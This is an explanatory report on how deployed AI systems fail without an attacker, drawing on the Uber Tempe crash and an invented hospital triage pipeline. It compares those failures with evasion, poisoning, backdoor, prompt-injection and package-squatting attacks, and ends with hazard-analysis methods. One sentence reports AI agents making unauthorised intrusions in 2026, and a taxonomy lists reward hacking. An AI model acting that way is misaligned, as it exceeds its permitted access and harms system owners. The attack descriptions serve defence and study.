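# How deployed AI systems fail without an attacker: pipeline faults and human overreliance

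## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it fails without an attacker

An AI model is a computer program, usually built by learning from data, that turns an input into an output such as a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as user interfaces or content filters. For safety purposes, a deployed AI system also includes the data feeds, software, procedures and people around the model in real use. Such a system can cause harm without being attacked, because its parts fit together badly, an early error spreads, or people accept output that is wrong. All three problems occurred in a fatal road crash in Arizona.

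### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 owned by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving, and an operator supervised it from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

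The Volvo carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Software combined their signals to detect an object, classify it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", predict where it would go and plan a path to avoid it. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was about 350 feet away and moving at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
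|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
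| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a vehicle can avoid an object without classifying it correctly. The software did more harm by discarding an object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, each time the object's class changed. It predicted an object's path from that history and from a typical goal for the class (a car or bicycle in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane). Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they were stationary. As the woman walked across the road, the software therefore treated her as a series of new objects, each either motionless or travelling along the next lane. The right label would have helped only partly, because Uber's designers had given pedestrians no goal of crossing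 away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only from measured velocity, and only while the label stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked, and avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a sharper onset of braking than the design allowed. Uber defined this as an emergency, in which the software held back its braking for one second, a period called action suppression. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, which would make the vehicle brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. During that second the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not sound an alert when the period began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the permitted braking could not prevent the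 collision, and the design did not allow full braking just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The Volvo hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both could detect pedestrians, and both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret signals, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. This was the manufacturer's own simulation and it assumed ideal sensors. The pedestrian function also had an upper limit of 43 mph,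 roughly the car's speed at the time. Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, provided some support for the result by restaging the crash with a dummy and a standard XC90, which either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

That left the operator to prevent the collision. Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel, but records show that her account was streaming a television program throughout the trip. The cabin camera recorded her looking down for 34 percent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and begin to react. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators per vehicle from two to one, and its supervisors rarely looked at the camera footage.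 The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. They listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

### What kind of failure it was

The sensors, the classifier, the path prediction, the planner and the brakes formed a pipeline, a chain of stages in which each uses the output of earlier ones. Several things went wrong in it, and they need separate names because they call for different remedies.

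The factory brakes are the clearest example of an integration failure, which is caused by the way parts are connected even though each part may work as specified. Investigators found no defect in the Volvo's brakes. Two sets of equipment could not run at the same time, so Uber switched one off without replacing everything it did. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority in which circumstances.

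The unstable labels started a cascade, in which an error spreads from one stage to later stages, sometimes with growing consequences. Each time the system changed the object's class, it erased the tracking history. Without that history, it predicted the wrong path and so did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The braking delay then took up one second of the remaining time. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. When Uber simulated the crash with a later version, the system recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version also treated crossing the road midblock as a possible goal, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

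The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its only alert about the woman came a fifth of a second before impact. Wrong output that triggers no software crash, alarm or error message is a silent failure. These failures are a problem for investigators as well as operators, because the error log contains no trace of them. In Tempe, the evidence was in the record of ordinary outputs, which Uber had kept and could play back.

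Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output or failing to check output that needed checking. The NTSB used the related term automation complacency, and cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures when a system rarely failed. Another related term, automation bias, is the tendency to give automated output too much weight against other evidence. The Uber operator relied on the software to drive, while Uber, by design, relied on her to handle emergencies, and neither arrangement had a working backup. The opposite error, underreliance, is rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right.

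It is harder to establish how typical Tempe is of AI failures. Vardhan (2026), in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures*, argues that most real-world failures start outside the model, for instance when a change in data format silently breaks an input or when software sends a request to the wrong version of a model. The article refers to post-incident analyses across the industry but gives no count of them. It is therefore good evidence that practitioners recognise these faults, but weak evidence that most failures start outside the model.

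### A hospital that sorts referral letters

A vehicle at 44 mph leaves little time for human review. Many deployed systems work more slowly and put a person at the end of the pipeline. The second example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate such a system.

A hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a week, 50 of them urgent. Software extracts the text from each letter. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text, reads the extracted text and fills in a form with the patient's age, symptoms and test results. A second model, the risk model, uses the form to flag cases that appear urgent. A nurse reviews every letter and can see whether it was flagged.

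The risk model learned its behaviour from examples, called training data, which here are past referrals, each with a record of whether it proved urgent. The model gives each letter a score, and the hospital has to choose a threshold, the score at which a letter is flagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system or person detects, so a model that flagged 45 of the 50 urgent letters would have a sensitivity of 90 percent. A flag on a letter that is not urgent is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold never reduces sensitivity and may raise it, but it usually adds false alarms, which take up the nurse's time and may lead her to discount the flag. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold, because a model that never flagged anything would classify 950 of 1,000 letters correctly, an accuracy of 95 percent, and would miss every urgent patient.

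Uber faced a version of this choice when it delayed braking to limit false alarms. It later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

Performance measured before launch may not last if the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on, a mismatch called distribution shift. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for reading scans that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to achieve a low average error by favoring common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises where the rare cases become common. In the invented hospital, a new clinic in the catchment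 area could change the mix of patients and raise the error rate without any change to the software.

It is harder to judge whether a part "works as specified" when that part learns. An ordinary software component has a written specification, but the National Academies point out that the specification for a component that learns is in effect a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. An investigator may therefore be unable to say whether the risk model broke its specification or met a case that the specification never covered, so the rest of the system has to allow for error. For example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, and if the object is novel and seems capable of moving, the vehicle should leave a very large margin. Uber's vehicle was about 100 metres from the woman when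 radar first detected her. Its software treated unknown objects as stationary, and counted them as obstacles only if they lay directly ahead.

The hospital can fail in much the same way as the vehicle. Suppose that a scanner feeds two sheets at once, and the second page of a letter, which mentions rapid weight loss, never reaches the extraction software. The software correctly extracts the page it has. The language model finds no mention of weight loss and leaves the field blank. The risk model treats the blank as the absence of the symptom and gives a low score. No component reports an error. The nurse sees a tidy form without a flag and, with hundreds of letters left to review, does not notice that the letter stops mid-sentence. Her review is the last chance to catch the missing page, and whether she catches it depends on how closely she still reads unflagged letters.

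The language model in this pipeline only fills in a form. If the hospital also let the model choose and carry out actions through software tools, such as booking appointments or writing to patients, the hospital would have an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes little to no human oversight in its definition of an agent. With so little oversight, a mistake could reach a patient before the nurse saw it.

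### Scope and order of the work

Nobody in Tempe was trying to make the vehicle fail. The operator broke a company rule but did not intend to cause a crash, and Uber had engineering reasons for the braking delay and the disabled brakes. This report covers such failures, which happen without an attacker, and compares them with attacks. The main attacks it considers are evasion, which alters an input so that a trained model gets it wrong, and poisoning, which corrupts training data or the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions. These categories differ in cause, but the harm may look identical. A missing page has the same effect on the risk model whether a scanner dropped it or somebody removed it.

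Whoever runs the hospital's system, or has to judge whether it is safe enough, starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The National Academies also put this step first in a functional safety assessment. Staff can use the list of hazards to work out which checks the incoming data need, and then calculate how far an error that gets past those checks would spread. They test each change to a model or to the software around it, because a change can invalidate earlier results. If the system includes an agent, they limit what it can do by mistake. Next they measure how much the nurse relies on the flag, and use the results to design her screen, her procedure and her authority to overrule the software. Once the system is in use, they monitor it and update the list of hazards with what they learn.

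## Comparing attacks on machine learning with failures that need no attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Their report (AI 100-2 E2025) is the current taxonomy of such attacks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. It does not cover flaws in design and implementation that cause failures without an adversary. The hospital with the referral system has to prepare for both kinds of failure, so it matters how much of the research on attacks also helps with accidents.

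### Evasion

An evasion attack takes place after training, when the model is in use. The attacker often changes the input so slightly that a person would still read it correctly. In one example from Vassilev and colleagues, researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

An attacker with full access to a model can calculate which changes will fool it. Starting from a photograph of a stop sign, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. The attacker shifts the pixels a little in those directions, undoes any part of the change that exceeds the allowed limits (here, the area that stickers may cover), and repeats these steps until the model classifies the picture as a speed limit sign. For stickers on a real sign, the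 attacker also has to account for different distances, angles and lighting.

An attacker without that access can send the model many slightly different inputs and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that make it fail, and use them against the real model, because inputs that work against one model often work against others.

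Two formulas describe the difference between ordinary testing and testing against evasion. Let f be the model, x an input, y the correct output, ℓ the loss, and E an average over inputs as they normally occur. Ordinary testing estimates the expected loss:

expected loss = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Testing against evasion replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing that input. Let δ be a change and Δ the set of changes that the attacker can make:

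worst-case loss = E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], where max is the highest value over all δ in Δ

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital's risk model misses 5 of the 50 urgent letters and wrongly flags 55 of the others. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 60 mistakes in 1,000 letters, or 0.06. If an attacker could cause another 240 mistakes by changing at most one word per letter, the worst-case loss for that kind of change is 0.30. The hospital can use the expected loss to plan the nurse's work in a normal week, and the worst-case loss to judge how much damage somebody with access to the letters could do.

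A low worst-case loss would also suggest that accidents cause little loss, but only accidents that resemble a change in Δ, such as a misread word. A missing page does not resemble one, and a test of one-word changes would probably never reveal that the risk model treats a blank field as the absence of a symptom.

### Poisoning

A poisoning attack takes place earlier, during training. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with a medical dataset for predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 percent, and the predicted dose changed by 75 percent for half of the patients.

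The attacker needs a way to get records into the training data, for instance by writing to a chatbot that learns from its users or by uploading files to a public collection. The developer then trains the model on the mixture as usual, and the finished model gives wrong outputs for inputs that nobody has touched. The difficult part is choosing the records, because the attacker has to predict how training will respond to them. Let C be the clean data, P the poisoned records, and θ the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Let V be the cases on which the attacker wants the model to fail, and L the average loss on a set of records. The attacker's problem is then:

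choose P to maximise L(V; θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(C ∪ P; θ)

The developer minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned records together (C ∪ P), and the attacker chooses P so that this training produces a bad model. P usually has a size limit, such as the 8 percent in the warfarin experiment. An attacker can also add records with false labels without calculating which records to use, but may then need many of them.

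The developer can notice the attack more easily if V covers all cases, because the usual performance measures then drop sharply. If V covers only a few cases, those measures barely change, and Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image.

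Honest mistakes in training data, like poisoned records, are harder to notice when they affect only a small group. If half of the hospital's past referrals had the wrong outcome on record, the poor results would be obvious before launch. But if one small clinic recorded weight in pounds while the others used kilograms, the overall figures would hardly change, and that clinic's patients would bear most of the risk. Nobody chose those records for their effect, so they would probably do less damage than the same number of poisoned ones. The hospital can look for both mistakes and poisoning by measuring performance separately for each clinic.

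### What the taxonomies include

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard tried to list both kinds of failure in one place. Their 11 intentional failures include poisoning, evasion, and attacks that extract private training data, copy a model or repurpose it. Only four, which involve a dishonest supplier, a tampered download or an ordinary software flaw, break the usual technical rules about access. In the other seven, the attacker uses the system much as any customer could, so an investigator who finds no sign of a break-in cannot rule out an attack.

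The six unintentional failures were:

- reward hacking, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that its designers did not want;
- side effects, in which it disrupts its surroundings while pursuing the goal;
- distributional shift, the mismatch between training and use that the hospital would face after a new clinic opened;
- natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong;
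- common corruptions, such as tilted or noisy images;
- incomplete testing, in which developers do not try the system under realistic conditions.

None of these categories covers cascades between components or overreliance by users. "Incomplete testing" would cover part of what went wrong in Tempe, but it would not lead an investigator to the software that erased an object's history whenever its label changed. According to the paper that presents the taxonomy, Microsoft did use it for security, giving all its engineers who build machine learning systems a threat model to work through before deployment and its security staff a standard way to classify vulnerabilities.

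NIST's taxonomy covers attacks in more detail, classifying them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The sticker attack happens at deployment, is meant to cause wrong outputs and requires control over the inputs. Poisoning happens in training and requires control over some of the data, the labels or the model. For systems that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds attacks through prompts. In indirect prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or a referral letter.

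The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, covers accidents. It divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control, and its category of systemic risks includes risks to human autonomy. The report is limited to general-purpose AI, which would include the hospital's language model but not its specialised risk model. A team that runs a pipeline with both models still has to add cascades and overreliance to its own list of hazards, which is one purpose of a hazard analysis.

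### Threat models and fault models

Security engineers start from a threat model, which describes an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The counterpart for accidents is a fault model, which describes how the parts of a system and the people around it can go wrong, and how often.

| | Threat model | Fault model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody wants a wrong result | Nobody wants the failure, though somebody may have accepted the risk |
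| What to estimate | The worst result within the attacker's means | How often each fault occurs and how much harm it does |
| Response to defences | The attacker studies the defence and changes method | The fault does not respond, but people and conditions change |
| Independence of errors | The attacker looks for inputs that defeat several checks at once | Errors may be unrelated or may share a cause, such as one bad scanner |
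| Who detects the failure | Often security staff, while the attacker tries to hide it | Operators, users or the people harmed, if anybody |
| What counts as a fix | The attack costs too much, even for somebody who knows the defence | The fault becomes rarer, or the system catches it before it does harm |

Defenders have had the most trouble with attackers who adapt to their defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year and defeated seven. Some of the defences had made the gradient useless to standard attacks without removing the weakness those attacks exploited. Vassilev and colleagues summarise the work of a later team that defeated 13 more. Researchers therefore now expect the inventor of a defence to test it against attacks designed specifically to beat it.

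Installing a page counter in a hospital will not change how often a scanner feeds two sheets at once. A test of the counter therefore stays informative until the equipment, the letters or the staff change. The counter may well change how staff behave, because a nurse who knows that software counts the pages may stop looking for letters that break off mid-sentence.

When a system has more than one check, it matters whether their errors are independent. Suppose the form check and the nurse each miss one faulty letter in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one faulty letter in a hundred will get past both. An attacker who knows both checks will try to produce only letters that get past both, so the one-in-a-hundred figure is no reassurance against an attack. It can also be wrong for accidents. If a blank field makes the form look complete to both the software and the nurse, they will tend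 to miss the same letters.

### Which defences work against both

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Vassilev and colleagues recommend it, together with access controls, against targeted poisoning. If the hospital discovers false training records, it can trace them to their source, remove everything from that source and retrain the model, whether the source was an intruder or a clinic that used the wrong unit. A digital signature can prove only that nobody has altered a record since the clinic signed it, so it would not reveal that the clinic had entered a weight in the wrong unit before signing.

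Input checks stop suspicious data before it reaches the model. A page counter can catch a missing page whatever the cause. But an attacker who knows about the counter could replace the page instead of removing it, so the counter protects better against accidents than against attacks. A similar check for training data leaves out any record that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This could remove accidental labelling errors as well as poisoned records, but it could also remove correct records of rare kinds of patient, which the hospital most needs to keep.

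Least privilege means giving each person and each piece of software only the access that a task requires. If the language model can fill in a form but cannot send messages, neither a misunderstanding nor a hidden instruction in a letter can make it write to a patient. Rollback returns the system to an earlier version of the model, the software or the data. It works only if the earlier version was sound, so the hospital has to know when the problem began. Rollback also helps when a defence, such as a security patch, brings the system down.

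Adversarial training is much more specific to attacks. The developer generates altered inputs that fool the model, labels them correctly and trains the model on them. Vassilev and colleagues rank it among the most promising defences against evasion, although it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Adversarial training does not correct a wrong unit. If a patient weighs 70 kilograms and the form shows 154 because the clinic used pounds, the risk model may give the right answer for a patient who weighs 154 kilograms. Training the model to ignore such a large difference would make it less accurate for patients who really are that heavy. Adversarial training also does not make an inattentive reviewer more careful. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary letters, the nurse has more mistakes to catch.

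### Whether real attackers use these methods

Much of the research on attacks on machine learning assumes an attacker who can calculate gradients or send a model many queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers mostly use simpler methods because they are cheaper and work well enough. Its authors come from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, and some of their evidence comes from systems in commercial use.

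One deployed system detects phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two researchers had to review 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be attempts to fool the model. The tricks were simple, such as a blurred or cropped logo or an altered company name, and phishers have used some of them for decades. The other 4,500 pages differed from the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. Some of them may still have been phishing pages, so they can't all be counted as cases without an attacker. But among the pages reviewed, differences from the training data caused uncertainty far more often than attempts at evasion did.

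The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A gradient-based attack can aim to make a model confidently wrong, so the reviewers would never have seen a page on which such an attack had fully succeeded. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that it is extremely difficult to tell a calculated attack from a good guess. In slides for a February 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

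Their argument about whole systems is stronger. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which check:

- whether software is performing the action automatically;
- whether the account obtained its access legitimately;
- whether its activity resembles abuse;
- whether the content itself breaks the rules.

The classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four layers and usually cannot tell which one blocked an attempt. Yet Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that only 20 percent included experiments on real systems. Testing a model in isolation gives little evidence of how the parts around it would stop an attack or pass on an accidental error.

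Simple methods can also defeat several models at once. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. One of these teams was a single person, who finished within 12 days. That person and the winning team both relied on their knowledge of web pages. The competition shows that an attacker may not need gradients, but not how often criminals use gradients.

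*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports the sceptical view for systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders normally cannot access such a model's gradients or query it freely, and network traffic must follow technical rules that limit how an attacker can alter it. The argument is good but covers only this setting. The paper relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and co-authors for its claim that nobody has found a real attacker using gradients against these systems, so it does not add an independent observation.

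Defenders of worst-case research reply that how attackers behave today is a poor guide to how they will behave in future. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already argued that a defence must withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. Vassilev and colleagues accept that full access to a model is a very strong assumption, but consider it useful for testing a system against the most capable adversary. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the point about gradients by assuming that an attacker without them would follow much the same procedure, trying random changes and keeping the best. That is plausible for automated attacks, but the phishers seem to have relied on experience and guesswork, which a random search does not represent.

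A survey of 271 practitioners, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, supports part of each position. The threat models behind the six most studied attacks all applied to some real uses of AI, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice. It makes sense for the hospital to deal with accidents and simple manipulation before sophisticated evasion. Worst-case tests become more valuable where outsiders can send many inputs to a model, or where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

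### What incident databases say about intent

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI, but their databases do not show what share of incidents had no attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held over 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

A broader search also found few cases. For *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 for real incidents in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and caused proven harm. Six incidents met all these conditions, 27 met them partly, and eight had too little detail to judge. In one of the six, internet users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce inflammatory messages. In another, criminals deceived a Chinese tax system's facial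 recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices.

The other entries in the databases are not all accidents, because they include malicious uses of AI, such as fake videos, in which the software did what its user wanted. Several reports can describe the same incident, and journalists may describe an evasion attack without calling it one. Tuovinen and Halunen add that companies may keep attacks secret to protect their reputation, and that self-driving cars may be prominent in the results because they attract so much attention.

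A handful of database entries cannot measure how often people try to deceive face verification systems. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Most attempts are not incidents, and the figure does not show how many succeeded.

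Accidents go unreported too, especially silent failures. If the hospital never finds out that a page was missing, it has nothing to report, and the patient may never learn why the appointment came late. Because some attacks and some accidents are missing from the databases, nobody can tell whether the databases overstate or understate the share of failures without an attacker. Nor can anybody use them to confirm Vardhan's claim that most failures start outside the model.

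An attacker's motives may be unclear even when the attack is confirmed. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* collects 32 AI security incidents and notes that published accounts often lack the details needed to establish motive. Many of those incidents were deliberate attacks made possible by careless neglect of ordinary security practice.

### Where accidents and attacks meet

An attacker can exploit the same weakness that causes an accidental failure. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that resizes images before a model classifies them. The attacker made the software produce a different picture, which the model then classified correctly. The hospital's missing page caused a similar failure, because the risk model responded to a form that no longer described the patient. Testing the model alone would not reveal the fault in either case.

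Intent can also be mixed or hard to establish. A family doctor might discover that the risk model reacts strongly to the words "weight loss" and start using them generously so that patients are seen sooner. The doctor would be deliberately manipulating an input, but may think of it as good care. Tuovinen and Halunen note that identical twins have reportedly got past both face and voice recognition. A twin could do so by mistake or to commit fraud, and in either case the operator would need a better way to tell the twins apart.

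An attacker can exploit a model's ordinary mistakes, such as invented package names. Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public registries. A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. Without an attacker, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker who notices that models tend to invent a particular name can register it and publish malicious code under it. The next programmer or AI agent to follow the recommendation then installs that code without seeing an error message.

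This attack depends on a false output and on somebody who accepts it without checking. It is neither evasion nor poisoning, because the attacker does not touch the model's inputs or its training data. In one of the six incidents that Tuovinen and Halunen identified, somebody replaced a component used by PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, with malicious code, and an unknown number of people downloaded it. No model had invented the component's name, but the incident shows what a malicious package can do. An organisation can reduce the risk from invented names, and from many harmful packages with real names, by letting people install only approved packages.

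In 2026, AI agents themselves also made unauthorised intrusions into computer systems. A threat model that assumes every attacker is outside the deployed system would not cover these incidents. Neither would a fault model that lists only components that stop working, because the agent does its damage while running.

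## Listing the hazards of a system before it is used

A hazard analysis has to cover working parts as well as failing ones, so the team needs to know how the parts and people affect one another.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes losses from hazards. A loss is damage to something people value, such as a patient's health. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether radioactive material escapes, but not the wind or the location of the nearest city, so the escape is the hazard. In the invented hospital, the loss is harm to a patient through late treatment, and the hazard is that an urgent referral waits in the routine queue.

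### Drawing the system

The team first decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including everything the designers have some control over. For the hospital, that means the scanner, the extraction software, both models, the nurse and her managers. It also means any software that uses the results, such as the booking program or a monthly report of flag counts used to decide how many urgent appointments to offer. People easily forget such a report because it isn't used to sort the letters.

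Arrows from the letter to the flag show how data flows, but not who can change what. The team therefore adds control actions, which are commands or decisions that affect what another part does, and feedback, which is the information that comes back. Leveson and Thomas place whoever has the most authority at the top, with control actions pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

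| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the threshold and the working hours | Risk model and nurse | Monthly waiting times |
| Nurse | Marks a referral as urgent or routine | Booking program | Confirmation of the appointment |
| Risk model | Flags a letter | Nurse | None |

In the last row, the software receives no information about whether anybody has seen the flag, which is a weakness. A drawing can also show a person who receives warnings but has no power to act on them, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same part, as with the brakes in Tempe. An arrow means only that a controller can send a command, and the recipient may not obey it.

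The team may be unsure whether the flag controls the nurse or only informs her. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, faced this question with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the software's alerts, the software is in effect a controller, even though it appears only to support them because they make the final decision. The team should draw what staff actually do, which may change on a day with twice the usual number of letters.

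### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through the system component by component, or step by step. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, followed this procedure:

1. List what each component or step has to do.
2. List its failure modes, the ways in which it could go wrong. It might do nothing, do only part of the job, do too much or do something unintended.
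3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls that could detect the failure, and score them from 1 (detection is very likely) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, and start with the highest.

The hospital's scanner has to capture every page, and one way it can fail is by feeding two sheets at once. The team might score this 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 216. A paper jam is more common, but it does little harm and everybody notices it, so its scores of 2, 6 and 1 give 12. If a page counter reduced the detection score for the double feed from 8 to 2, its risk priority number would fall to 54.

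Multiplying the scores can also produce a bad ranking. A rare fault that could kill a patient (10 × 2 × 3 = 60) ranks below a moderate nuisance (4 × 5 × 5 = 100). The team should therefore discuss every failure with a high severity score, whatever its risk priority number.

Teams that run out of ideas at the second step can use a checklist of the layers in which an AI system can fail. Lin and Zhang (2025) list 11 in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, from hardware and power supply to monitoring and the coordination of agents. Their chapter is conceptual and does not test whether the list helps analysts find more failures.

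### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with one harmful event, asks what could directly produce it, and repeats the question for each answer until the causes are specific enough to prevent or measure. AND joins causes that must occur together, and OR joins causes that are each sufficient. A small tree for the hospital looks like this:

- **An urgent patient waits in the routine queue**, which requires both of the following:
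  - **The letter has no flag**, because the scanner dropped a page, OR the language model left out a symptom, OR the risk model scored a complete form too low.
  - **AND the nurse does not recognise the urgency**, because her copy lacks the same page, OR because she only skims letters without a flag.

The nurse is a weak backup for the software when the page is missing, even though an AND joins their branches, because that fault appears in both. The team therefore cannot multiply the probabilities of the two branches as if they were independent. The tree also covers only the event at the top, so the hospital would need a second tree for a different hazard, such as false alarms that fill the urgent clinic and delay other patients.

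### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Car ferries in Washington State once came to a standstill because the rental cars aboard would not start at port. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry's movement triggered it. Leveson and Thomas use this case and several aircraft accidents to show that a system can fail even when every component works as designed.

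They developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control actions and feedback, looks for ways in which each control action could cause a hazard, and then works out why that might happen. Thomas (2013) lists four types of unsafe control action. Applied to the risk model's flag, they give this table:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible result | Requirement |
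|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model does not flag an urgent letter with a missing page | The patient waits in the routine queue | Staff must complete a letter before the model scores it |
| Wrongly given | The model flags many routine letters | Urgent patients wait behind routine ones | Managers must limit false alarms to a number that the nurse can handle |
| Given too early or too late | The model correctly flags a letter after the nurse's shift has ended | Nobody acts on the flag | Every flag must reach somebody on duty who can act on it |
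| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The flag disappears when somebody opens the letter | A colleague who takes over sees an ordinary letter | The flag must remain until somebody has made a decision |

The late flag could arise as follows. The hospital requires the risk model to score every letter on the day it arrives, and the model does so at 6 pm. On Friday the nurse reads a new letter at 4:30 pm, sees no flag, marks the letter as routine and goes home at 5 pm. The model flags it at 6 pm. On Monday her screen shows only new letters, so she never sees the flag.

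The FMEA would probably reveal no fault here, because the model does its job correctly and on the required day. The fault tree includes a letter without a flag, but its listed causes don't include a correct flag that comes too late. An experienced analyst might think of this cause with either method, but STPA requires the analyst to consider timing for every control action.

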